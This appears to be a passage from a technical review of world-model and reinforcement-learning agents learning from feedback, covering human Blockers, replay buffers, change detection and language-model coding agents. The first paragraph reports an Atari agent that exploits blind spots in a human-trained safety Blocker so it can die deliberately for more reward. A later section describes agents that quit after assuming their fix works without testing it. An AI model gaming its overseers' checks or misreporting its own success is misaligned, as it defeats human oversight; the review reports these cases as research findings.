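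In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level was the catastrophe, the method failed at first. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to a corner, where it looked different from the Blocker's training images, and waited for the Coyote to kill it. This resembles model exploitation, except that the agent found errors in the Blocker instead of a world model. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

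The time a person has to spend is

T = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per decision, N is the number of dangerous examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to check to find one of them. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, ρ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was this careful from the start would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would need at least a year of oversight. They suggest having the agent seek out dangers early, while a person is watching, or calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar or dangerous situation.

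Their tests covered only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. If a car enters a bend too fast, it may be too late to prevent a crash by the time the danger becomes obvious.

A block also records what the person expected to happen, which may be wrong. If a technician blocks the resurfaced ramp because it was slippery last year, the Blocker learns to keep the robot off it, so the robot never gathers the evidence that the ramp is no longer slippery.

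Newer methods use interventions in other ways. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF gives the agent a negative reward when an intervention starts, so the person's correction doesn't have to be nearly perfect. HIL-SERL, the comparison method in the WorldSample experiments, stores the corrections as training data. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a person as a backup. Saunders and colleagues also suggested asking people to explain why an action is dangerous. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) combines such explanations with a learned world model.

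### Recorded and generated accidents

Developers can't let self-driving cars crash on public roads to learn from the accidents, so they look for accidents in recordings, but most recordings contain none. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) explains that crashes are rare and that the drivers who collect the data usually resolve conflicts before they become dangerous.

Suppose 500 recordings show a pedestrian stepping into the road, and the driver brakes in all of them. None shows what happens if the driver doesn't brake, so a world model trained on them may predict that the pedestrian will be unharmed whatever the car does. Unlike the robot's belief about the ramp, this false belief is optimistic. Acting on it would correct it, but the car would hit someone in the process.

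The paper's solution is to train the world model on videos of real accidents as well as routine driving. The researchers then used sensor data from staged pedestrian crossings to test whether the model chose suitable actions. A recorded accident is real feedback, although the accident happened to another driver. It can show what happens after a late swerve, but crash videos alone can't show how often late swerves end in crashes, because they leave out the swerves that didn't.

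Developers also generate rare events. Waymo (2026) says its world model can simulate a tornado or a meeting with an elephant, which would be almost impossible to record in large numbers. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) shows generated scenes with tigers and horses on the road. *M4World* (2026) adapted its model to a few real clips of a truck carrying trees, then generated more. Training on these generated clips helped a detector find such trucks without making it noticeably worse at its usual work.

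A generated accident tests the policy against the world model's predictions, but gives no evidence that those predictions are correct. Suppose the model predicts that a car on a wet road needs 20 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, when it actually needs 30. In a generated scene, a child runs out 25 metres ahead, the car brakes at once, and it stops with 5 metres to spare. However many times the policy passes this test, the car would still hit the child in reality. Each pass shows only that the policy brakes in time if the car can stop within 20 metres.

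Simulated tests are still useful because if the car brakes too late even in the model, developers have probably found a fault in the policy without hurting anyone. A generator can also pass on knowledge that the policy lacks. Waymo's model, for example, builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and can draw on what Genie 3 learned about things Waymo's cars have rarely or never recorded. But the evidence for that knowledge comes from the data the generator learned from, not from the scenes it generates.

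Wang and colleagues say that a world model's value as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates and on whether its scenarios cover the conditions that matter. If a policy is tested in the same model it trained in, the test may miss the errors the policy learned. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds that a generator steered towards danger may produce only a few kinds of accident, and that unfiltered synthetic data can bias a planner or make its confidence less accurate. The field has no standard way to measure how well generated events cover real ones or whether they make driving safer.

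Robot researchers also generate failures. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes using a world model to alter successful demonstrations so that they fail, pairing each failure with a correction, and filtering out implausible results. A filter can reject a prediction in which a cup passes through a table, but it may miss one in which the cup slides too far. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), which addresses world models' insensitivity to failure, instead checks the outcomes of altered actions by executing them. Execution provides evidence from outside the model, but researchers can use it only for failures whose consequences are acceptable or that they can reproduce safely.

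### Forgetting the disasters that an agent avoids

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster stops collecting examples of it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows that the agent can then forget the danger and repeat the mistake. Old disasters eventually drop out of a replay buffer that holds only recent steps, and they become a tiny share of one that holds everything. For example, 100 disasters make up 1% of the first 10,000 steps but 0.001% of 10 million. Further training can then change the network's predictions about the dangerous states, and the recent data contains nothing to correct them.

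In a simple test game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill moves left (downhill) or right (uphill). It earns more reward higher up but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning agent that uses a neural network, quickly learned to stay on the hill. But with further training, it came to move right from every position and fell off again.

Saunders and colleagues found the same problem in Pong. Even after training, the agent tried to enter the forbidden area in about 1.2% of episodes, and the Blocker had to stop it. Removing the randomness from the agent's choices raised the rate to 7.9%. With learning turned off, the rate was 0.3% with random choices and zero without them. Another agent, which had no Blocker but received a penalty larger than the most it could earn in a game, also kept returning to the area. Even a large penalty does little to deter an agent that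 forgets where the penalty applies.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a network that predicts the chance of a disaster within the next few steps. After each disaster, the steps just before it go into a danger buffer, and earlier steps go into a safe buffer. The fear network always trains on equal numbers from both, so old disasters remain half of its data however rare they become. The Q-learning target becomes

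r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where F is the predicted chance of disaster and λ is the strength of the fear.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced deaths. In Freeway, the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross the road, while an ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time available. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear scored more but died about as often, perhaps because the extra points outweighed the deaths.

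A fear network also has to predict danger early enough for the agent to recover. When an agent was learning to balance a pole on a cart, some fear networks predicted danger only in the last five steps before failure, which was too late. Lipton and colleagues therefore counted the last 20 steps as dangerous. They also tried replaying disasters more often without a fear network, but this did no better than an ordinary DQN.

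A perfectly accurate fear network provably reduces average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward is at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.005 per step with λ at 0.5. With λ at 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, the bound is 0.4, which would be a large loss.

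Later work continues this idea. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) develops another fear-based reward. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Feariosity, which combines fear with curiosity in a world model and treats threatening experiences specially in replay.

An agent with intrinsic fear still has to experience disasters, or get examples of them from elsewhere, before its fear network can recognize them. Keeping those examples permanently can also make the network's predictions outdated. If workers resurface the ramp, the old slips stay in the danger buffer and make up half of the network's training data. The network may keep classifying the ramp as dangerous, and if the robot stays away, it will add no safe crossings to the other half.

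## Correcting the model from observed outcomes

A technician drives the delivery robot over the resurfaced ramp in the rain, and it doesn't slip, which contradicts its world model. Before the robot changes its route, it has to store the new transitions, draw some of them for training, adjust the model's weights, and replan with the adjusted model. The correction can fail at any of these steps. Wang and colleagues treat feedback and update as a separate stage in their account of world-model safety, because an error can remain after an update and continue to affect decisions.

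### One transition in a thousand

Suppose the replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions, of which 100 are new crossings of the ramp. Many agents train on small random batches in which every transition is equally likely to appear. A batch of 256 includes at least one new crossing about 23% of the time, and the agent needs about 390 batches to use each new crossing once on average.

More training makes up for this delay, but it doesn't stop the old data from outvoting the new. Suppose 900 of the older transitions are also wet ramp crossings, with a slip rate of 0.25, and the rate on the new surface is 0.02. However long the network trains, the prediction that best fits all 1,000 crossings is

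0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.227

The robot takes the ramp only if its estimate is below 0.06. With 900 old crossings in the buffer, bringing the estimate down to 0.06 would take 4,275 new crossings.

Most buffers are first-in, first-out, so a full buffer discards its oldest transition each time it stores a new one. An old crossing can stay until another 100,000 transitions have arrived. A smaller buffer would lose the old crossings sooner, but it would also lose any other transitions the robot hasn't repeated lately, such as those on the route to an office that rarely gets parcels.

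### A reward that changes in one place

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test of whether an agent can use this kind of evidence. They based it on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and animals. LoCA stands for local change adaptation.

The environment has two end points on opposite sides, T1 and T2. Reaching T1 earns 4 points, reaching T2 earns 2, and nothing else earns anything. With the discount factor of 0.97 that they used in a small grid, T1 is the better goal unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. A trained agent therefore heads for T1 from almost everywhere. The test then has three phases:

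1. The agent trains across the whole environment until it has learned the task.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1. Every episode now starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent can't leave, and nothing tells the agent that the reward has changed.
3. The agent trains across the whole environment again, with the new reward.

At the start of phase 3, an ideal planner should go straight to T2. It has seen many times that T1 now gives a reward of 1, and it learned in phase 1 how to reach T2 and what reward T2 gives. The test removes the problem of exploration, because the agent can't avoid the evidence that T1's reward has changed.

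Van Seijen and colleagues score an agent by its LoCA regret:

Σ (1 − f) × Δ

The sum is over tests during phase 3, f is the share of test episodes that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An ideal planner scores zero. On a version of Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, MuZero's best score was 2,240 and a model-free method's was 7,300. MuZero used some of what it had learned in phase 2, but it still needed more training, even though the task is very simple. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer that searches for actions before every move, never learned the task well enough to get a score.

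*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if, by the end of phase 2, it gets close to the best possible return from starting points everywhere. PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed the test on a simulated arm with two joints and two targets, which they observed through camera images.

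When DreamerV2 kept all its data, it went on overestimating the reward at T1 through phases 2 and 3, because its buffer still held so many old visits. Wan and colleagues also tried emptying the buffer when the change happened and refilling it with 50 random episodes. The prediction at T1 became correct, but the model forgot the rewards everywhere else. So discarding all the old data may not be enough, even if the agent does it exactly when the world changes.

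### Dropping the oldest neighbours

A better response is to discard only the data that the new evidence replaces. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) does this by changing the storage rule. When a new transition arrives and the buffer already holds enough transitions that began in a similar state, it deletes the oldest of these and keeps the rest of its data.

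To judge similarity, the agent first moves around at random and trains a small network to turn each state into a list of numbers. Training moves two states' lists closer together if a single action leads from one state to the other, and further apart otherwise. Two states then count as neighbours if the distance between their lists is below a fixed limit.

If the buffer keeps at most 100 wet crossings of the ramp, the estimate falls below 0.06 after 83 new crossings, when only 17 old ones remain. The same drop took 4,275 crossings when the buffer kept everything.

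With this buffer, DreamerV2 and PlaNet both passed the LoCA test. At the end of phase 2, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1. With a large ordinary buffer it predicted about 2.5, and with a small one it got T1 right but no longer predicted the reward at T2 correctly. The new buffer also needed far less space, holding about 30,000 transitions on Mountain Car, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed.

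In a small grid world, two agents with large ordinary buffers reached nearly the best return in phase 2, but then got worse. For a while, their buffers held enough new visits to T1 to correct the reward and enough old data to preserve the rest of what the agents had learned. A researcher who stopped the experiment then would have concluded that a large buffer was good enough.

These tests changed only rewards, in environments that were easy to explore. If a door closes, states that used to be neighbours may end up far apart, and a similarity network that is no longer being trained will still treat them as close. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say that the network would then have to keep learning. Another problem arises because the method compares transitions only by their starting states, not by their actions. If the robot always leaves the loading bay by the corridor, those departures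 will gradually replace its records of leaving by the ramp, until the buffer holds no evidence about the ramp.

The limit on neighbours also involves a trade-off. If the robot keeps only its last 20 crossings, it will notice a new surface quickly. But two slips among them would raise the estimate to 0.1, and the robot would abandon the ramp. On a good ramp with a true slip rate of 0.02, there is a 6% chance of at least two slips in any 20 crossings. A short memory is even worse for rare disasters, which may not happen once in 20 crossings.

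### Replaying what the model gets wrong

An agent can also keep its old data but use the new data more often. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, give each stored transition a priority:

p = cβᵛ + (|L| + ε)ᵅ

Here v is the number of times the agent has trained on the transition, and L is the model's loss on it, which is large when the model predicts the transition badly. The agent samples each transition with probability proportional to its priority. Kauvar and colleagues set c to 10,000 and both β and α to 0.7, with ε as a small constant. A new transition enters the buffer with a priority of 100,000.

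Suppose each old transition in the buffer of 100,000 has a priority of 10. The 100 new crossings then make up 91% of the first draws instead of 0.1%. If we ignore the loss term, their share falls to about half once the agent has used each of them once, and to 4% after ten uses each. The agent therefore samples the new data heavily at first, and after that the loss determines how often it samples them.

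Kauvar and colleagues tested this with an experiment adapted from animal behaviour research. A Plan2Explore agent, which seeks out situations where its networks' predictions differ, explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a magenta ball appeared. Animals investigate a new object sooner in a familiar place, but the agent took ten times longer to interact with the ball than when the ball had been there from the start. Even after the agent had seen the ball for tens of thousands of steps, its model predicted the ball badly because almost all its training data showed an empty arena. With Curious Replay, the agent began interacting with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner. With only one half of the formula, whichever half it was, the agent took about four times as long as with both.

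In a second test, simulated bodies had restricted movement for 500,000 steps and then became free to move. Halfway through the next 500,000 steps, DreamerV2 had an average return of 508 with Curious Replay and 121 without it. Curious Replay also raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5% to 19.4% on the survival game Crafter, where each new tool gives the agent something new to learn about. On 20 control tasks where nothing changed, DreamerV3's average score stayed about the same (735 against 740).

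Curious Replay helped most when the agent had to learn something new. Adding a ball to the arena doesn't make the old recordings of the empty arena false, but resurfacing the ramp contradicts the old slips. Once a model has learned the new surface, it predicts those slips badly, so their loss rises when the agent next draws them, and the formula makes the agent replay them more. Kauvar and colleagues say their method isn't designed for changes in reward like those in LoCA. An agent could combine the two repairs, because one changes what the agent stores and the other changes what it replays.

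### Networks that forget and networks that stop learning

A neural network stores its knowledge of the ramp and the corridor in the same weights, so training on one can damage its predictions about the other. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happened to DreamerV2 when Wan and colleagues emptied its buffer. They also built a simpler agent in which each prediction depends on only a few weights, so learning about one place barely affects others. That agent passed the LoCA test on Mountain Car, but a version with neural networks didn't, even with the best settings they found.

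Replaying old data is still the usual protection against forgetting. Kauvar and colleagues put the ball in the arena and removed it a million steps later. With Curious Replay, the model showed no sign of forgetting the ball, but when they emptied the replay buffer instead, its error rose sharply. Language-model agents can avoid the problem by keeping corrections as notes in their context, which leaves their weights unchanged.

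A network can also lose its ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as distinguishing one pair of image categories and then another. Standard networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. The same thing happened to a simulated walking robot when the friction of the floor kept changing. As training went on, more of the networks' units stopped responding to their inputs, and the weights grew larger. They largely prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

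An engineer can check for forgetting by testing the model on old situations that haven't changed. To check for loss of plasticity, the engineer can train the old network and a new one on the same recent data. If the new network learns the ramp's surface much faster, the fault is in the old network, not the buffer.

The walking robot learned without a world model, so the result doesn't show how quickly world models lose plasticity. The Craftax policies that improved little after long practice inside Keller and colleagues' model may have lost plasticity, or they may have come to pick the same actions so consistently that they rarely tried others. More updates don't necessarily help a world model either. When Kauvar and colleagues trained DreamerV2 eight times as often on Crafter, its score stayed at about 11%. It rose to 15.7% when they also used Curious Replay.

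### A corrected model with an old policy

The robot's model may now predict the new surface correctly, but the robot will still take the corridor if its policy or values haven't changed. Wan and colleagues showed this with three simple agents that store their models in tables and can't suffer from forgetting. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed the LoCA test.

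The agent that passed updated the value of a randomly chosen state after each step. The lower reward at T1 could therefore affect values across the whole grid, even while the agent was stuck near T1. Another agent had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the state it was in, so its values outside the zone still reflected a reward of 4. Wan and colleagues think that MuZero fails partly because it updates values only for states on the paths it has played.

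The third agent's model predicted where the agent would be two steps later, given only its next action. That position also depends on the second action, and the model's predictions reflected the agent's old habit of heading for T1. When the agent considered a step towards T2, the model predicted that the next step would bring it back, so the planner couldn't find a route to T2. In van Seijen and colleagues' experiments, a five-step model learned a single task faster than a one-step model, but its LoCA regret was about 20 times as high (34,770 against 1,680).

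Both failing planners earned less in phase 2 than a model-free agent that hadn't changed its policy. The model-free agent kept going to T1 and collected 1 point, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A partly corrected planner can therefore do worse than an agent that ignores the evidence.

Dreamer retrains its policy on rollouts that start from states in the replay buffer. If the buffer holds only recent states from one part of the environment, the policy will get little practice anywhere else, even with a perfect model.

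### Mixing real and imagined data

Agents that train on both real and imagined transitions need a mixing ratio, which is the share of each batch that comes from the model. Suppose the model overstates every reward by 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the real and imagined transitions cover the same situations, the estimated values are too high by

m × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10m

where m is the imagined share. With only imagined data, the error is 10 points. The common practice of using 5 to 20 imagined transitions for each real one gives an error of 8.3 to 9.5, and a share of 30% gives an error of 3. More training at the same ratio doesn't reduce the error. Short rollouts keep prediction errors from building up within a rollout, but they don't remove this bias.

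For the robot arm in WorldSample, Xue and colleagues set the imagined share with

ρ = 0.3 / (1 + κHᵖ)

where H is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are, and κ and p are constants. (In practice they use a linear approximation.) With both constants at 1, the share is 10% when H is 2 and rises to 30% as H falls to zero. Early in training, when the policy is unsure, it learns mostly from real outcomes.

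Without this schedule, success on the block-fitting task fell from 95% to 61%, slightly below the 63% that the method with no world model achieved. When Xue and colleagues instead removed the rule that balances imagined successes and failures, success was 76%. Removing both gave 86%, which is hard to explain if each rule protects the policy separately, although the robot in that run also practised for much longer.

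Xue and colleagues also compared WorldSample with WMPO, which used the same adapted world model but improved the policy only inside it. WMPO averaged 69% over the five tasks and WorldSample averaged 82%. On the hardest task, moving a ring from one pillar to another, WMPO scored 23% and WorldSample 42%. WMPO's policy had trained until it stopped improving in the model, so more training there probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

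The schedule could cause problems after the environment changes. A policy that has settled on its choices has low entropy, so the system uses the most imagined data even if the change has made the model out of date. In that case, it would be better to set the amount of imagined data by the model's recent prediction error.

If the robot corrects its model but keeps the imagined rollouts it generated beforehand, the policy will keep learning from the old mistake. The robot also needs to delete those rollouts and generate new ones.

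### Collecting data where the planner goes

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) deals with a related mismatch. Suppose a person drives the delivery robot down the middle of the corridor for a week, and the robot fits a model to the recordings. Its planner then picks a route that saves time by cutting a corner, where the model has no data and wrongly predicts a clear path. Another week of careful driving wouldn't correct the prediction, because the person never cuts the corner.

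Their remedy is data aggregation:

1. Fit the model to all the data so far.
2. Plan a policy with this model.
3. Run the policy in the environment and record what happens.
4. Record about as many transitions from a separate exploration source, such as the person's driving.
5. Add both to the data and repeat.

After the robot clips the corner once or twice, the next model predicts the collision. Ross and Bagnell prove that if some model of the chosen type fits the combined data well, the method will find a policy nearly as good as any other policy whose situations the exploration source covers. "Agnostic" means that the model doesn't have to be exactly right.

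The policy's own trips expose only predictions that are too favourable, so the exploration source has to expose those that are too unfavourable, such as an outdated belief about a ramp. If the person never drives over the ramp either, the guarantee doesn't cover policies that use it.

Xue and colleagues measured how much a robot's own practice improves a video world model. They scored the model's predictions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels for each tenfold fall in squared pixel error. The model scored 10.3 decibels after training on human demonstrations alone, 28.4 after training on the robot's practice alone, and 29.7 after training on both. The test clips also came from the robot's practice, which favours a model trained on such data, but these are the situations the model has to predict for the policy.

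### Robots that retrain between trials

Several robot systems from 2026 apply data aggregation to video models. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* calls the general idea co-evolution, in which real evidence keeps updating both the agent and its model. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, give the most detailed account. They started with π0.5 and 25 demonstrations for each of five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. Each round went as follows:

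1. The robot made 50 real attempts at each kind of task, and people recorded which ones succeeded.
2. The world model trained on all the real attempts so far, including the failures, together with the large robot dataset it had first learned from. The older data keep it from fitting too closely to a few hundred attempts.
3. The policy made 500 attempts at each task inside the updated model, and a vision-language model judged which ones succeeded.
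4. The policy learned to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined.

After two rounds, average success was 39.2 percentage points higher than at the start. A policy that had the same number of trials but learned only from its successful real attempts finished 11.6 points lower. The real trials alone therefore probably account for about 28 of the 39 points, and the world model for the rest. On the drawing task, results got worse when Guo and colleagues either halved the number of imagined attempts or left the real successes out of the policy's training.

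The loop also made the model less optimistic. Guo and colleagues replayed the robot's recorded actions in the model for 50 clips, of which 30 had succeeded in reality and 20 had failed:

| World model's training data | Successes it predicted correctly | Failures it predicted correctly | Failures it predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28 of 30 | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

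A model trained almost entirely on successes also predicts success for most failures. The updated model wrongly predicted failure for two more real successes, but this matters less here because a false failure deprives the policy of one example, while a false success trains it to imitate a mistake.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that after two rounds, success rose from 13.3% to 50.0% on one real task and from 26.7% to 53.3% on another. Each test had 30 physical trials, so the gains were 11 and 8 more successes. The paper's learning curves come from tests inside the world model, so only these final tests measure the robot's real performance. *World-Gymnast* also updated its model with new real data, and its policy reached 95% success at closing a drawer.

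These robots worked in places that stayed the same, so these results don't show whether the loop would adapt to a change. How quickly it adapts would probably depend on which data each system keeps. Guo and colleagues' model keeps every real attempt from earlier rounds, which would slow its adaptation if someone replaced the whiteboard with a rougher one. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* ran a modified version of their loop in a simulator, training the model on the current round's attempts and a fixed set of older recordings. This version should adapt faster, unless the older recordings contradict the new ones. It also checks whether each imagined video follows the robot's commands before the policy can learn from it, because a video can show a task succeeding through movements that don't match those commands.

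### Telling change from chance

All these repairs would work better if the agent could detect when its old data had become wrong. One slip-free crossing is only weak evidence that the surface has changed, since three in four crossings were slip-free on the old surface, so the robot needs to combine evidence from many crossings.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a standard way to do this in 1954, the cumulative sum test. After each crossing, the robot adds

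ln (probability of this outcome after the change / probability before it)

to a running score, and resets the score to zero whenever it becomes negative. If the score passes a threshold, the robot concludes that the ramp has changed. To test for a fall in the slip rate from 0.25 to 0.02, a clean crossing adds ln(0.98/0.75), or 0.27, and a slip subtracts 2.53. With a threshold of 4.6, the robot needs 18 clean crossings in a row, or about nine more for each slip along the way.

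If nothing has changed, this threshold gives a false alarm at most once in 100 crossings on average. Raising it to 6.9 lowers that to once in 1,000, and the robot then needs 26 clean crossings in a row. Detection is still much faster than waiting for 4,275 crossings to outweigh the old ones. The test needs a guess at the new slip rate. Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes a method that instead learns the new rate from the data since the last change, keeping a probability for every possible time since that change.

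The size of a prediction error alone doesn't show whether something has changed. A model that correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is still off by half on every flip. It is more useful to compare the actual error with the expected error, which requires a model that predicts probabilities and not just one outcome. The direction of the errors also matters, because a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row produces errors of the usual size that all point the same way.

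Curious Replay uses the raw loss to prioritize transitions, so it might replay noisy ones too often. Kauvar and colleagues tested this by showing a random image behind a walking figure at every step, and their method did as well as ordinary replay. But every transition in that test was equally noisy, so noise gave no transition priority over another. A harder test would have a robot pass a flickering screen in only one of several corridors.

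The agent also has to work out what has changed. If the robot's predictions fail only on the ramp, the surface is the likely cause, and the robot can discard only its old data about the ramp. If they fail on every route, a worn wheel or a faulty sensor is more likely, and most of its old data may be out of date.

The same test, with the signs reversed, can detect a change for the worse. A slip adds 2.53 and a clean crossing subtracts 0.27, so two slips in a row are enough to pass the threshold of 4.6. A false alarm in this direction is harder to undo, because the robot stops using the ramp and its detector gets no more data about it.

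## Language-model agents that rely on reasoning over feedback

A language-model agent usually has no separate world model that an engineer could inspect, test and refit. It uses the same weights to predict the results of an action and to choose the action, and it makes its predictions by reasoning in text. For example, an agent repairing a program that prints the wrong delivery dates may write that the fault must be in the time-zone conversion, and that changing line 40 will make the test pass. This prediction functions as a rollout, although the system doesn't label it as one.

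Developers usually keep the weights fixed after deployment, so feedback can affect the agent only through its context or a later training run. In the context, an error message appears alongside the agent's own reasoning, which may outweigh it. If the agent has already written three pages attributing a failure to time zones, one line about a missing file may not change its diagnosis. A training run changes the weights permanently, but it often gives each attempt a single score. A score of zero doesn't show whether the agent ran the wrong test or misread the result.

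### Predicting instead of testing

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, made an early study of agents that predict results when they could have checked them. They ran 19 language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from public software projects, and collected 4,018 trajectories, or logs of what each agent did and what came back. (The paper's results section puts the number at 3,908.) They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback, and they describe three patterns:

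- Analysis paralysis: the agent writes longer and longer plans but carries out little of them.
- Rogue actions: after an error, the agent issues several actions at once, each of which assumes that the one before it worked.
- Premature disengagement: the agent stops because it predicts that its repair works, or that the task can't be done, without checking.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each log for overthinking from 0 to 10, without access to the repair's final test results. Four experts scored 20 of the logs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

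Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. In the regressions, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, and about 16 percentage points lower for other models. Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and the others averaged 2.2. The paper's introduction describes this as "nearly three times higher", but 3.5 is about 1.6 times 2.2.

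Other causes could explain these correlations. A weak model or a hard fault could lead to both long plans and a failed repair. The score may also partly measure failure itself, because a run that ends with an untested change or a string of errors has usually failed, whatever the cause.

Cuadron and colleagues also used the score to choose between repeated attempts by OpenAI's o1, which can run at low or high reasoning effort:

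| How o1 ran | Cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, low effort | $400 | 21.0% |
| Two attempts, low effort, keeping the one with less overthinking | $800 | 27.3% |
| Three attempts, low effort, keeping the one with the least | $1,200 | 30.3% |
| One attempt, high effort | $1,400 | 29.1% |

Picking one of the two attempts at random would solve about 21%, so the judge's choice added about 6 points. This makes the score useful, but it doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, because the judge may have been detecting repairs that looked unfinished. A fair test would have the same judge pick the attempt more likely to have worked, then compare the solve rates. The $800 is exactly twice the price of one attempt, so it seems to leave out the cost of the judge.

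More reasoning can evidently go together with better use of feedback, despite the term "overthinking", because o1 had a slightly higher overthinking score at low effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43). The way an agent takes actions mattered more. When o1 at high effort could call its tools in a format built into the model, instead of writing commands as ordinary text, it solved 47.7% of the problems, up from 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some "rogue actions" may therefore have come from an awkward interface. Cuadron and colleagues point out that the same change helped much less on another test, from 36% to 41%, so it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

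Newer models have replaced all the main ones in the study, and the benchmark is flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests add error to all the success rates above. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

Later work describes similar behaviour without repeating the experiment. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives cases in which an agent did worse when it reasoned explicitly. In one, it did a calculation without the code tool and got it wrong, while the version without explicit reasoning used the tool and got it right. In another, it assumed that an online document was inaccessible and didn't search for it. In a third, it searched for confirmation of a strong belief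 instead of searching for the answer. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often reasoning does harm. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) identifies both too much and too little reasoning as recurring failures, so telling every agent to think less would be a poor remedy. Shen and colleagues' experiment on test websites is better evidence about cause, because they changed the amount of interaction directly and success rose.

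### Poor questions and poor updating

A software agent can run a test at any time. Other agents have to get their evidence by asking a person, so the quality of that evidence depends on their questions. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when such agents train only on final outcomes. The paper divides the agent's work into action selection, which is choosing what to ask, and belief tracking, which is updating its beliefs based on the answer.

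In one of their tasks, MediQ, the agent reads a short description of a patient and a medical question with a fixed list of possible answers. It questions a simulated patient, updates its confidence in each answer, and then picks one. In another task, the agent estimates how much a user cares about various features of a set of items. Suppose the items are films, and the agent asks the user to compare two of them on humour and suspense. If one film has more of both, every user who likes either will prefer it, so the agent learns nothing from the reply. A useful question asks the user to choose between a funnier film and a more suspenseful one.

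When an agent makes poor use of answers, the value of asking good questions is harder to detect in training. Suppose a good question would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 40% to 90% if the agent used the answer properly. An agent that always does so gains 50 percentage points by asking, while one that does so only one time in ten gains 5. Training uses only whether each final diagnosis was right, so luck can obscure these gains. Detecting the 50-point gain with reasonable confidence would take five or six attempts with the question and as many without it, but detecting the 5-point gain would take about 800 of each.

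Poor questions also keep the agent from getting better at updating. If the patient keeps replying "I can't answer that", the agent has nothing to update on and can only guess from the initial description, so training rewards good guessing. Zou and colleagues call the combination information self-locking. The delivery robot that avoids the ramp has a similar problem, but the language-model agent's habit is trained into its weights and affects every later conversation.

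In a test of the first half of this argument, a hand-written rule or a stronger model did the updating while the agent's questions and answers were kept fixed. The quality of the questions then correlated much more closely with the final reward. During ordinary training, reward rose, but updating improved only a little and the questions got no better or got worse.

For the second half, they replaced everything the patient said with "Unknown":

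| | Accuracy with real answers | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

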